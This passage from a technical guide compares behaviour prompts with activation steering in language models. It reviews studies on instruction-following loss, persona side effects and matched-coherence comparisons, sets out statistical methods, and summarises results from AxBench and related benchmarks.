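1. Give a model a set of problems and keep the ones it solves.
2. Take five constraints from each correct answer, such as its length, a keyword or the method it used.
3. Add them to the problem and run the model again.
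4. Report the share of problems it still solves.

A model can fail a problem it has already solved when constraints are added to the prompt, even though its earlier correct answer met them. With the constraints added, the best of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only 91.4% of the problems it had previously solved, averaged over mathematics, coding and questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved 50.8% of its coding problems again.

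These figures overstate the effect of the constraints. Some of the first successes were lucky, so any change of wording will produce some new failures. Qi and colleagues checked this on mathematics with a paraphrase that was as long as the constrained prompt but added no constraints. Of the problems they had first solved, six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% again with the paraphrase and 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints. The constraints therefore account for a loss of about three to eight points. In five of the six models, the paraphrase alone produced about half of the total drop or more, though Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible. They report no such control for coding, where the largest losses occurred.

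In another test, Qi and colleagues required models to include between one and 16 keywords in their answers to mathematics problems. On average, the models satisfied over 94% of these constraints but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved without them. Measuring adherence alone would have missed this loss, most of which came with the first five keywords.

Telling the model to put the correct solution first didn't reliably help. More reasoning doesn't always help either. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models consistently made them worse at following exact rules, such as avoiding commas.

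### What a persona changes

Many behaviour prompts assign a role, such as "answer as a cardiologist". Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied the side effects of assigning roles, using about 1,340 pairs of prompts for each of eight models. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote each task with and without the role. Both versions contained the same one to three IFEval-style instructions. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

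A program checked whether responses followed the instructions. An LLM judge scored the rest from 1 to 5, using checklists written from the version without the role. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | All instructions followed: without / with role | Expert depth: without / with role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% / 55.6% | 3.24 / 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% / 58.3% | 3.45 / 3.83 |
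| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% / 60.1% | 3.28 / 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% / 58.0% | 3.26 / 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 58.9% | 1.99 / 2.04 |

Instruction following fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, but the overall task score rose in most of them, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the main exception. The task score combines domain correctness, expert depth, completeness and consistency across turns. A developer who looked only at that score would usually conclude that the role had helped.

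In one example, a user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a 13th month's salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model wrote only the pattern. When told to act as an "analyst", it added an introduction and explanatory notes containing four commas. It also wrote that the pattern had no commas, so it had applied the rule only to the pattern and not to the rest of its answer.

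Roles also made answers longer, which explains some of the apparent gain in quality. In the Qwen models, expert depth rose by 0.97 points overall but by 0.46 when the paired answers were similar in length. But roles cut the odds of meeting an instruction to about an eighth, whether or not Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

Giving a model a role can also lead it to invent facts. The judge marked answers down for specific claims that nothing in the conversation supported, such as statistics or citations. Most models did slightly worse on this with a role, but in the Qwen models the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. The likely reason is that longer, more specific answers have more room for invention, but a false citation still misleads the reader. In an extreme case, a model with no role refused to write a medical case study, but as a "Medical Researcher" it wrote one with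 unsupported references.

The evidence that roles make answers more accurate is weak. Ji and colleagues had four judges score the same 200 pairs. All four rated the answers with roles as more complete, but on domain correctness, two rated them slightly higher and two slightly lower.

The loss in instruction following may be avoidable. The roles in this study were short phrases that didn't say which instructions took priority. In the *PersonaFactory* experiment described earlier, style prompts that gave priority to the user's format instructions had almost no effect on compliance. That experiment used different models and prompts, so it isn't a direct test, but adding a line about priority is the obvious first fix to try.

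Roles seem to do much less harm when the model can't write freely. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied decision models, which don't write text but estimate how likely each option on a fixed list is to be right. He tested five personas and five polite phrases on Jev, the study's main model, using 2,400 items from four datasets. On average, personas lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and polite phrases lowered it by 0.1. Effects were also small on other models, though one lost 1.4 points with polite phrases. A decision model can't add commas or invent a citation, so these results don't show that personas are harmless in open-ended writing.

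Even a choice from a fixed list can change if the persona describes how to decide. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) gave different personas to the chair of a simulated clinical team. On a subset of ten cases, the team chose to operate immediately 60% of the time with a neutral chair, 97% with an autocratic one and 3% with an avoidant one. The sample is tiny, but when the researchers changed the model or the wording of the personas, the autocratic and avoidant chairs still shifted the rate in the same directions, by at least 30 percentage points each.

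### Side effects to measure

Run each of these checks with and without the behaviour prompt, keeping everything else the same.

| Side effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Use questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face in practice. Count how many answers the prompt breaks and how many it fixes. |
| Ignored instructions | Include the rules already in the system prompt, plus a few that a program can check. |
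| Invented facts | In a sample of answers, look up the names, statistics and citations that the question didn't supply. |
| Changed length | Compare median lengths and the share of answers that reach the limit. |
| Lower coherence | Score the answers as written, then again with the formatting removed. |

The counts of broken and fixed answers help show whether a loss of accuracy could be chance. Suppose a prompt breaks 18 of 200 answers and fixes 6, a net loss of six points. If the prompt were equally likely to break or fix an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A prompt that breaks 46 of the 200 and fixes 34 has the same net loss, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

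A developer should rewrite the prompt if it clearly lowers accuracy or makes the model break rules the application needs, even when the target behaviour is strong and the text is coherent. The developer should decide how much loss is acceptable before the test. Good first changes are to remove requirements, say which instructions take priority, and move formatting to a second step. Longer answers justify a rewrite only if users need short ones or the extra text contains invented facts. If coherence recovers when the formatting is removed, the problem is probably in the judge's rubric, and the prompt can stay.

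## Setting up a fair comparison with steering

A prompt produces a certain amount of the target behaviour at a certain level of coherence, while a steering vector produces a different combination of the two at each strength. Increasing the strength usually gives more of the behaviour and worse text, so the same vector can look powerful or harmless depending on which strength the researcher chooses.

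### A curve and a point

Steering and prompting can be compared on a graph with coherence on the horizontal axis and the target behaviour on the vertical axis. The unprompted model is normally at the bottom right, where the text is coherent and shows little of the behaviour. Increasing the steering strength traces a curve up and to the left from there. Each prompt is a single point. If the point lies above the curve, the prompt produces more of the behaviour than steering does at the same coherence.

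Beyond a certain strength, steering harder makes both the behaviour and the text worse. In *PIVOT* (2026), a study of steering AI tutors towards particular teaching moves, the share of answers with the intended move rose at first as steering strength increased, peaked at moderate strengths and then fell. Relevance and fluency stayed high up to moderate strengths and then dropped sharply.

Without the curve, behaviour scores are hard to interpret. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering did well on personality traits, but its average coherence was low and its relevance averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. The coherence and relevance averages cover all trials, so they don't show how good the text was in the trials where steering did well.

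### Comparing at the same coherence

A matched-coherence comparison measures how much behaviour the two methods produce when their text is equally coherent. It has four steps:

1. Score the prompted answers for behaviour and coherence. Their average coherence is the target.
2. Remove the behaviour prompt, steer the model at a range of strengths on the same questions, and score those answers in the same way.
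3. Find the two strengths whose coherence is just above and just below the target.
4. Draw a straight line between those two results and read off the behaviour score at the target.

In symbols, if the two settings have behaviour scores b₁ and b₂ at coherence c₁ and c₂, the score at the target c is

b = b₁ + (b₂ − b₁) × (c₁ − c) ÷ (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose a vector scores 40 on the trait at coherence 84 and, at a higher strength, 60 at coherence 76. A target coherence of 80 is halfway between the two, so the matched score is 40 + 20 × 4/8 = 50. A prompt that scores 55 at coherence 80 therefore beats the vector by five points, even though the vector reached 60 at the higher strength.

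Heyman and Vandeputte find the two settings with a binary search. They start with a strength halfway between 0 and 10, raise it if the text is more coherent than the target and lower it if not, and keep halving the range. The table shows their results for a standard difference-in-means vector added at one layer, with trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Model | Vector at coherence 80 | Vector at the prompt's coherence | Prompt |
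|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 28.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 30.2 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 34.8 | 71.6 |

On Qwen, the result depends on the coherence level at which we score the vector. At the same coherence as the prompted text, the vector produces less than half as much of the traits as the prompt does. The vector seems to beat the prompt if we take its score at coherence 80, but the prompted text was more coherent than that. This is the simplest kind of vector, and some of the trained interventions in the same study do much better.

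The matched score is an estimate for a strength that may never have been run, so running that strength is a useful check. The method also assumes that coherence falls steadily with strength and that the behaviour hasn't yet peaked. Izawa and colleagues found that the curves of different steering methods often bend back and cross, which makes a comparison at one coherence level unstable. For each coherence level, they take the highest trait score that a method reached at that level or higher. They then average these scores from coherence 80 up to the highest level that every method reached. This works well for ranking steering methods, but a single prompt has no curve to average. A researcher could get several points by testing weaker and stronger wordings.

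A simpler alternative is to count an answer as a success only if it shows the behaviour and is readable. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, so an answer steered towards cats fails if it reads "cat cat cat cat". The rule applies equally to prompts and vectors, but it doesn't penalise a loss of coherence that leaves the text readable.

### Giving both methods the same effort

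Researchers need to choose the steering strength, like the prompt, on different questions from those used for the final score. Wu and colleagues did this in *AxBench*, but they used only five instructions per concept to choose among 14 strengths and another five to test the chosen strength. The choice for any one concept may therefore be poor, but the average over 500 concepts is still informative.

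Ye and colleagues show how to check whether selecting the best settings has distorted a result. Their main scores are the best each method reached over a grid of layers and strengths, which measures what steering could achieve with ideal settings. To check for distortion, they split the questions at random five times, each time choosing the settings on one part and testing them on the other. The best source of activations for building a vector still beat the worst by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. They compared steering methods with each other, but the same check would work for comparing steering with prompts.

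Heyman and Vandeputte separated tuning from testing further by tuning their settings on apathy and humour and testing them on different traits, the three in the table.

Both methods should also get a similar number of tries. In *AxBench*, prompting won with a single try per concept even though steering got more, which makes the result more convincing. If steering had won, we couldn't have told whether the vector was better or steering had just had more tries.

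Other studies tune steering too little. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a commercial steering tool only at the vendor's recommended strength. This shows what a user would get by default, but they acknowledge that a lower strength might have done less damage. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a similar limitation in its choice of layers and strengths, which were especially hard to tune when four vectors acted at once. The range of strengths used in training can also matter. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), training a steering method with strengths from 60 to 600 could severely reduce its performance.

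A reasonable solution is to let the researcher try the same number of configurations for each method, such as 20 wordings of the prompt and 20 steering settings (five strengths at each of four layers). The researcher should then choose the best configuration of each method by the same rule, for example the one that shows the target behaviour most while keeping a coherence score of at least 80. Reporting the average over all the prompts is also useful, because it shows what a less careful writer would get. But comparing that average with the best steering strength favours steering, just as comparing the best prompt with a default strength favours prompting.

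Both methods should also have access to the same examples. Wu and colleagues trained their vectors on 144 labelled examples per concept, and they could have put a few of the positive ones in the prompt.

### Other choices that affect the result

How the vector is made can matter more than its strength. Ye and colleagues made vectors from the activations at the end of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model has answered. These succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors made by averaging over answers that already showed the behaviour, which is a common method. Showing that a prompt beats only the second kind of vector therefore doesn't show that it beats steering in general.

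The place where the vector enters the model also matters. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means vector scored 0.322 out of 2 on *AxBench* at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Izawa and colleagues compared places within a layer when steering Qwen2.5 7B towards humour. Their averaged trait score was 17.8 when they changed the whole activation, as is usual, and 60.7 when they changed the output of just three attention heads.

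Prompting may do better relative to steering as models get larger. In *AxBench*, prompting's average score was about 50% higher on the nine-billion-parameter model than on the two-billion one, while the best steering method's score fell slightly. Results from a small model are therefore weak evidence about a large one, and averaging over both hides the trend.

Steering can also change the length of answers, and a judge may reward longer ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, an unsteered model's answers to questions about compassion averaged several hundred tokens, while the steered answers were far shorter. The study therefore compared some measurements on only the first 50 tokens. For judged answers, every method should have the same generous length limit recommended earlier.

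Finally, the same judge should score every method blind, as described earlier. Ye and colleagues also hid the model, method, layer and strength from the people checking their judge, who agreed with it on 87% of answers. A second judge was more lenient overall, but the main pattern was the same.

### Why the unprompted model must be included

Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or professional, on 171 multiple-choice exam questions that the models answered with written reasoning. An LLM judge scored the behaviour out of five.

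| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 |

The prompt barely changed the behaviour, adding only 0.02 points on the larger model. Without the first column, a reader might think that the prompt worked moderately well and steering a little better. The scores are also not matched for coherence. On the smaller model, coherence was 4.62 out of five with the prompt and 2.24 with steering.

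The control also shows which behaviours had room to change. With no prompt, both models already scored 4.9 for being professional, because exam questions tend to get formal answers, but only 1.0 for being humorous. Averaging over both kinds of behaviour makes every method look weaker than it is, so the gain over the control should be reported separately for each behaviour.

A program that checks the behaviour needs the same control. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, four models satisfied IFEval's format instructions 6.8% to 11.9% of the time when those instructions were left out of the prompt.

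### Testing whether the difference is real

Both methods answer the same questions, so the comparison should be made question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one method's score from the other's on each question and calculating

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of questions)

The 95% confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

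Suppose a prompt scores 6 points higher than a steering vector on average over 100 questions. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 25, but the differences on each question have a standard deviation of only 20, because some questions bring out the behaviour more easily with either method. The standard error is 20 ÷ √100 = 2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 9.9. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.5 and an interval from −0.9 to 12.9, which includes zero.

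Averaging several answers to each question makes even smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two models can detect a difference as small as about 11 percentage points, and a paired one about 8. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4.

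However, several answers to the same question are not independent. Heyman and Vandeputte's test has 20 questions per trait with ten answers each, or 200 answers in all. Miller works through a case where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. In that case, 20 questions with ten answers each give a standard error of about 7 points for one method's success rate, while 200 questions with one answer each give about 3.5. Once each question has a few answers, adding questions helps more than adding answers. Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, because a lower temperature can change the behaviour itself.

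With only 20 questions, even the correct formula is unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One option for a small test is to flip the sign of each question's average difference at random, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one.

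The uncertainty in a matched-coherence score also includes uncertainty in the match. The simplest way to account for this is to draw a new set of questions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, keep all the answers to each question together, and redo the whole calculation, including the interpolation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval, though this too is rough with few questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample whole questions and estimate how many questions a study needs. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when a study covers many behaviours, because 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

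A precise result for three traits applies only to those traits. Showing that one method is better in general requires testing many behaviours, and the uncertainty interval has to reflect how much the difference between the methods varies across them.

### What to report

A published comparison should include at least the following:

- The behaviour and coherence scores of the unprompted model, the prompt, and steering at every strength tested, for each model and behaviour.
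- The steering score at the prompt's coherence, and the two strengths used to calculate it.
- The full text of the final prompt, the number of prompts tried, and the number of layers and strengths tried.
- How the vector was made and where it was added.
- Which questions were used for tuning and which for testing, with the number of answers to each.
- The length limit, the median length for each method, and the share of answers cut off.
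- The judge, its rubric, and whether it knew which method it was scoring.
- The average paired difference with its confidence interval.
- A few answers from each method, picked at random.

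## What the comparisons found

Prompting has outperformed steering in most published comparisons, though few of them compared the two methods at equal coherence. Steering has done as well as or better than prompting mainly on small models, on broad traits, and when the prompt was a single short phrase.

### *AxBench*

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published *AxBench* to find out whether steering could replace prompting or finetuning. Earlier tests had compared only a few methods on toy problems. For each of four settings (two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B), they drew 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, they picked ten everyday instructions from a public collection and used every method to work the concept into the model's answers. They used half of the instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other half to score the methods on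 the 0-to-2 scale described earlier.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
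| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A prompt doesn't act at any particular layer. Its scores differ between layers because each layer's SAE supplied its own concepts.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, is a steering vector trained both to make responses containing a concept more likely and to detect that concept in text. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but Wu and colleagues class it with finetuning. If it is counted as steering, then steering tied with prompting on the small model, where LoReFT and prompting scored within 0.01 of each other.

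ReFT-r1 fell further behind prompting on the larger model. On the small model, it reached 91% of the prompt's score at layer 10 and 70% at layer 20, but in the two larger-model settings it reached 59% and 37%. Wu and colleagues call it competitive with prompting on the small model, which seems fair for layer 10 but generous for layer 20.

Even on the larger model, the prompt scored little more than half the maximum, probably partly because some concepts, such as rental equipment, are hard to work into an answer about another subject. The main results also don't include a score for the unprompted model, so we can't tell how much of the SAE features' 0.165 came from steering.

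Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A method's detection score was a poor guide to how well it steered the model towards producing the concept. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.940 at detection, but steering with its direction scored only 0.098. When they used labelled examples to help pick SAE features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. A developer should therefore choose a vector by reading the text the model produces with it.

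Two features of the design may have made the simple vectors perform worse. First, GPT-4o mini wrote the training responses that contained the concept and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, each to a different set of instructions. The difference in means may therefore include differences in how the two models write. Second, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts' automatic labels lean towards particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Newer methods do better on the same benchmark, including one by Heyman and Vandeputte that compares favourably with prompting.

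### Broad traits and exact words

A later benchmark shows how much the choice of concepts matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 goals about personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to express autonomy. The second level specifies how to do it, for example through self-directed choice, and the third requires an exact expression, such as "self-authored" or "hooray".

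They also made cleaner training data. Each question had one answer that met the goal and one that did the opposite, and the two answers differed in as few words as possible. They trained the vectors on 70 such pairs per goal and used five more questions to choose the strength. An LLM judge scored the answers to 30 test questions on the same three criteria as in *AxBench*, but from 0 to 4.

The table averages their published scores over the three kinds of goal and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). RePS is a vector trained directly on the pairs.

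| Goal | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt with three example pairs | Difference in means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.99 | 2.85 | 3.14 | 2.79 | 2.89 |
| Manner | 1.02 | 3.06 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 2.98 | 3.20 | 0.13 | 1.31 |

On broad goals, steering was about as good as a prompt without examples. RePS scored 0.02 to 0.06 points higher than that prompt on all three models. On Gemma, even the difference in means beat both prompts at broad changes to language, such as making the text more redundant (2.98 against 2.72 and 2.60). The paper's text slightly understates this, giving the difference in means an average of 2.76 for broad goals on Gemma, while the scores in the paper's own table average 3.00.

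The prompt with examples is the fairer comparison, since the vectors also used examples. It did much better than both vectors on Qwen and Llama and matched them on Gemma, even though it used only three pairs of examples and the vectors used 70.

The difference in means had almost no effect on exact wording. This isn't very surprising, because a constant vector pushes every token in the same direction. That suits a general tone but not a word that should appear once, in the right place, whereas a prompt can include the word itself. If many *AxBench* concepts are closer to particular words than to broad traits, the benchmark tested simple vectors on the kind of goal they are worst at. The *AxBench* score of 0.239 is probably too pessimistic for a broad goal, such as making an assistant sceptical.

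### Better labels for SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs in a May 2026 response to *AxBench*. They suspected that the features had been labelled badly, so researchers were steering towards a different concept from the one they intended.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. They measured the share of tokens in each post at which a feature was active, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags, kept features that seemed likely to affect the model's output, and took the 50 best matches from each forum.

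On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums then scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* and more than three times the original SAE score. But prompting also improved, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than the original labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen write that their steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". The claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" holds for the difference in means but not for prompting, the baseline that most developers would use.

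Most of the remaining gap between steering and prompting seems to come from the quality of the answers, since steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction. Other cases were milder. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model still gave the French for "good evening" but added a reminder to drink responsibly.

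The improvement is real but hard to compare with the original result, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from features and kept the ones that worked best, while Wu and colleagues started from a random list of concepts. A developer usually starts from a behaviour and needs a feature for it, and there may not be a good one. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The tuning differed too. Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say in their reply that *AxBench* used one strength for all features. The reply also chose a strength for each feature, but used 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, which makes the choice more reliable. It also fixed each feature at a set value, whereas *AxBench* added a vector.

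One of Jørgensen and Hansen's two objections to the benchmark is that the judge makes mistakes. When they steered with a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave the drawing zero for the concept. Such errors lower the scores, but it isn't clear that they hurt steering more than prompting. A small trial with Danish students found no clear bias.

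The other objection is that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to treat a loss to prompting as proof that SAE features are meaningless. It matters less to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, since that training has already been done. Jørgensen and Hansen more or less accept this. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its main use in research.

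### When the prompt barely works

In the test of 14 behaviours on 171 exam questions described earlier, Sprejer and colleagues compared a strong intervention with a very weak one, though the result is often summed up as a win for prompting. The prompt included a short description of the behaviour. The steering came from Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns such a description into changes to several SAE features. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that tell them apart, and works out a value for each feature.

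Steering moved the behaviour score more than the prompt did. This is what happened to the rest of the answer:

| | No prompt | Prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

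The prompt didn't reduce coherence, but it also barely changed the models' behaviour, adding 0.2 points out of five to the average behaviour score on the smaller model and almost nothing on the larger one. Such a small change to the text was unlikely to damage it. The result shows that Auto Steer is destructive at its default strength, but not that a prompt could produce as much humour or empathy while keeping the answers intact, because this prompt didn't.

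Steering did the most damage with some of the behaviours that exam answers normally lack. On the smaller model, steering towards humour reduced coherence to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2%. Steering towards an "educational" style reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Steering towards conciseness or diplomacy left accuracy at 60.8%, but the unsteered model was already quite diplomatic, so there was less to change. Individual answers tended to score either 1 or 5 for behaviour, so an average of 3.3 describes a method that works completely on some answers and not at all on others.

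Sprejer and colleagues also report that coherence and accuracy are correlated across answers, at 0.302 on the smaller model and 0.307 on the larger. Answers were correct 30–35% of the time when their coherence score was near 1 and 70–90% of the time when it was 5. They conclude that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its prose.

Losing coherence may make answers less accurate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between coherence and accuracy is 0.3, which means that coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that comes from the scoring, which counted an answer without the required answer tag as wrong even if the model had reached the right option. Incoherent answers often lacked the tag. Hard questions could also produce answers that are both incoherent and wrong. Separating these explanations would require counting the untagged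 answers separately and comparing answers to the same question.

The correlation is too low for a coherence score to replace a test of accuracy, so the distinction matters when choosing a coherence measure. It may not matter much to a developer, since the answer is unusable either way.

### Steering and prompting for summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, ran the comparison most favourable to steering. They had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and tried to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the summaries. Summaries are a good test because they can be checked against the source, which exposes invented content even when the prose is fluent.

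Braun and colleagues computed their steering vectors as differences in means, mostly from 100 pairs of short texts, and tried strengths from −5 to 5. Their prompts added one phrase to the request for a summary, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints". They used one phrase for each direction and gave no sign of having tried others.

They conclude that steering controls small models more strongly than prompting does, and that the two are on par for larger models. The table gives their results on news articles for the smallest Llama, which has one billion weights. They used the same steering strengths with a negative sign to lower sentiment or make the language more complex.

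| Goal | Neutral prompt | Prompt for the goal | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More positive (scale −1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| More negative (scale −1 to 1) | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| More on topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simpler (US school grade) | 12.58 | 10.35 | 10.24 | 11.10 |
| More complex (US school grade) | 12.58 | 15.15 | 13.72 | 14.29 |

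These numbers only partly support the conclusion. Braun and colleagues write that steering at strength 1 matches or exceeds prompting for topic and sentiment, but for positive sentiment it falls short (0.20 against 0.27). It is level with the prompt on the other two. For reading level, the prompt is as good as steering in one direction and better in the other. (The grades above come from one of their two readability models. Their main table averages both, although a high score means easy text on one and difficult text on the other, so the average is hard to interpret.)

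Steering has a clear advantage on this model only at strength 2, which is useful only if the summaries are still usable there. Braun and colleagues say that quality falls substantially above 2, but a check in their appendix suggests that it falls sooner. An LLM judge scored 250 summaries at each strength, apparently from steering for reading level. Fluency was 0.98 out of 1 without steering and at least 0.93 at strengths of 1 and −1. It was about 0.7 at 1.5 and −1.5, 0.45 at 2, and 0.38 at −2. Faithfulness to the source fell more slowly, from 0.93 to just under 0.7 at 2 and −2.

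Sentiment vectors did less damage than some other vectors, so the summaries behind the 0.79 may have been better than this. They may also have been partly gibberish, since even an incoherent string of happy words gets a high sentiment score.

Braun and colleagues describe the breakdown in two stages. In the first, the model invents facts that suit the target. One article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism for wrongly claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. Steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the small Llama wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent, and a coherence judge following the rules recommended earlier would give it the top score.

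In the second stage, at higher strengths, the summary turns into a loop of words associated with the target. Toxicity is the extreme case. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama, steering had no visible effect on toxicity until a strength of about 2, probably because of the model's safety training, and by then the text was becoming incoherent. One steered summary from the smallest Llama ended in a single repeated swear word.

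To measure the first stage, Braun and colleagues checked 25 summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the source.

| Model and goal | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, reading level | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Steering raised the count in every row. Steering Llama 8B towards more complex language at strength −1.5 also raised it, from one to two. Braun and colleagues add that steering sentiment causes significantly more invention than steering reading level. That is plausible, since a cheerful summary of bad news needs positive content that the source may not contain, but with counts this small the difference could be chance. The table also doesn't include prompting. A prompt that asks for optimism could cause invention for the same reason, and it would be useful to know whether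 it does.

Prompts had almost no effect on quality, as scored by the automatic measures. Asking for a particular sentiment made summaries slightly less similar to the human reference summaries, which is to be expected because the references were neutral.

The claim about larger models is harder to check, because Braun and colleagues give numbers for the comparison only for the smallest Llama and show the others in charts. The charts do show prompting working better as models grow. Prompting for a topic worked on Llama models with three and eight billion weights but not on the one-billion model, and prompts changed reading level more in larger models. Steering also improved with size, because larger models tolerated stronger steering, but it improved less than prompting did. In the abstract, Braun and colleagues write only that prompting "offers weaker control", without mentioning the effect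 of model size.

The study shows that steering can change a small model's behaviour more than one untuned phrase can, but with some loss of accuracy and readability. It doesn't show that steering would beat the best of 20 phrases.

### Comparing judgements with people's

All of these studies score text. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested the narrower question of whether an intervention can change which properties a model uses to judge similarity. They used 46 round objects, some fruit and vegetables and the rest man-made. Given one object, the model had to choose which of two others was more similar to it, either in size or in kind. Each answer is a single name, so the task barely tests coherence.

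Prompts that named the dimension gave the most accurate answers for both size and kind on Gemma 2 9B and 27B and Qwen2.5 14B. The other methods were a difference in means, an SAE feature (Gemma 2 9B only) and a task vector (an activation copied from a prompt that demonstrates the task).

Studdiford and colleagues then tested whether the models judged similarity as people do. For each method, they used 2,500 judgements to make a map that places objects judged similar close together, and correlated it with a map made from human judgements. They report that prompting had an advantage when similarity was judged by kind, but not when it was judged by size. They also give figures for a neutral prompt, which asks for the most similar object without saying in what respect, and these make the result easier to interpret.

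| Correlation with human map | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, neutral prompt | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Kind, prompt naming it | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Kind, difference in means | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Size, neutral prompt | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Size, prompt naming it | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

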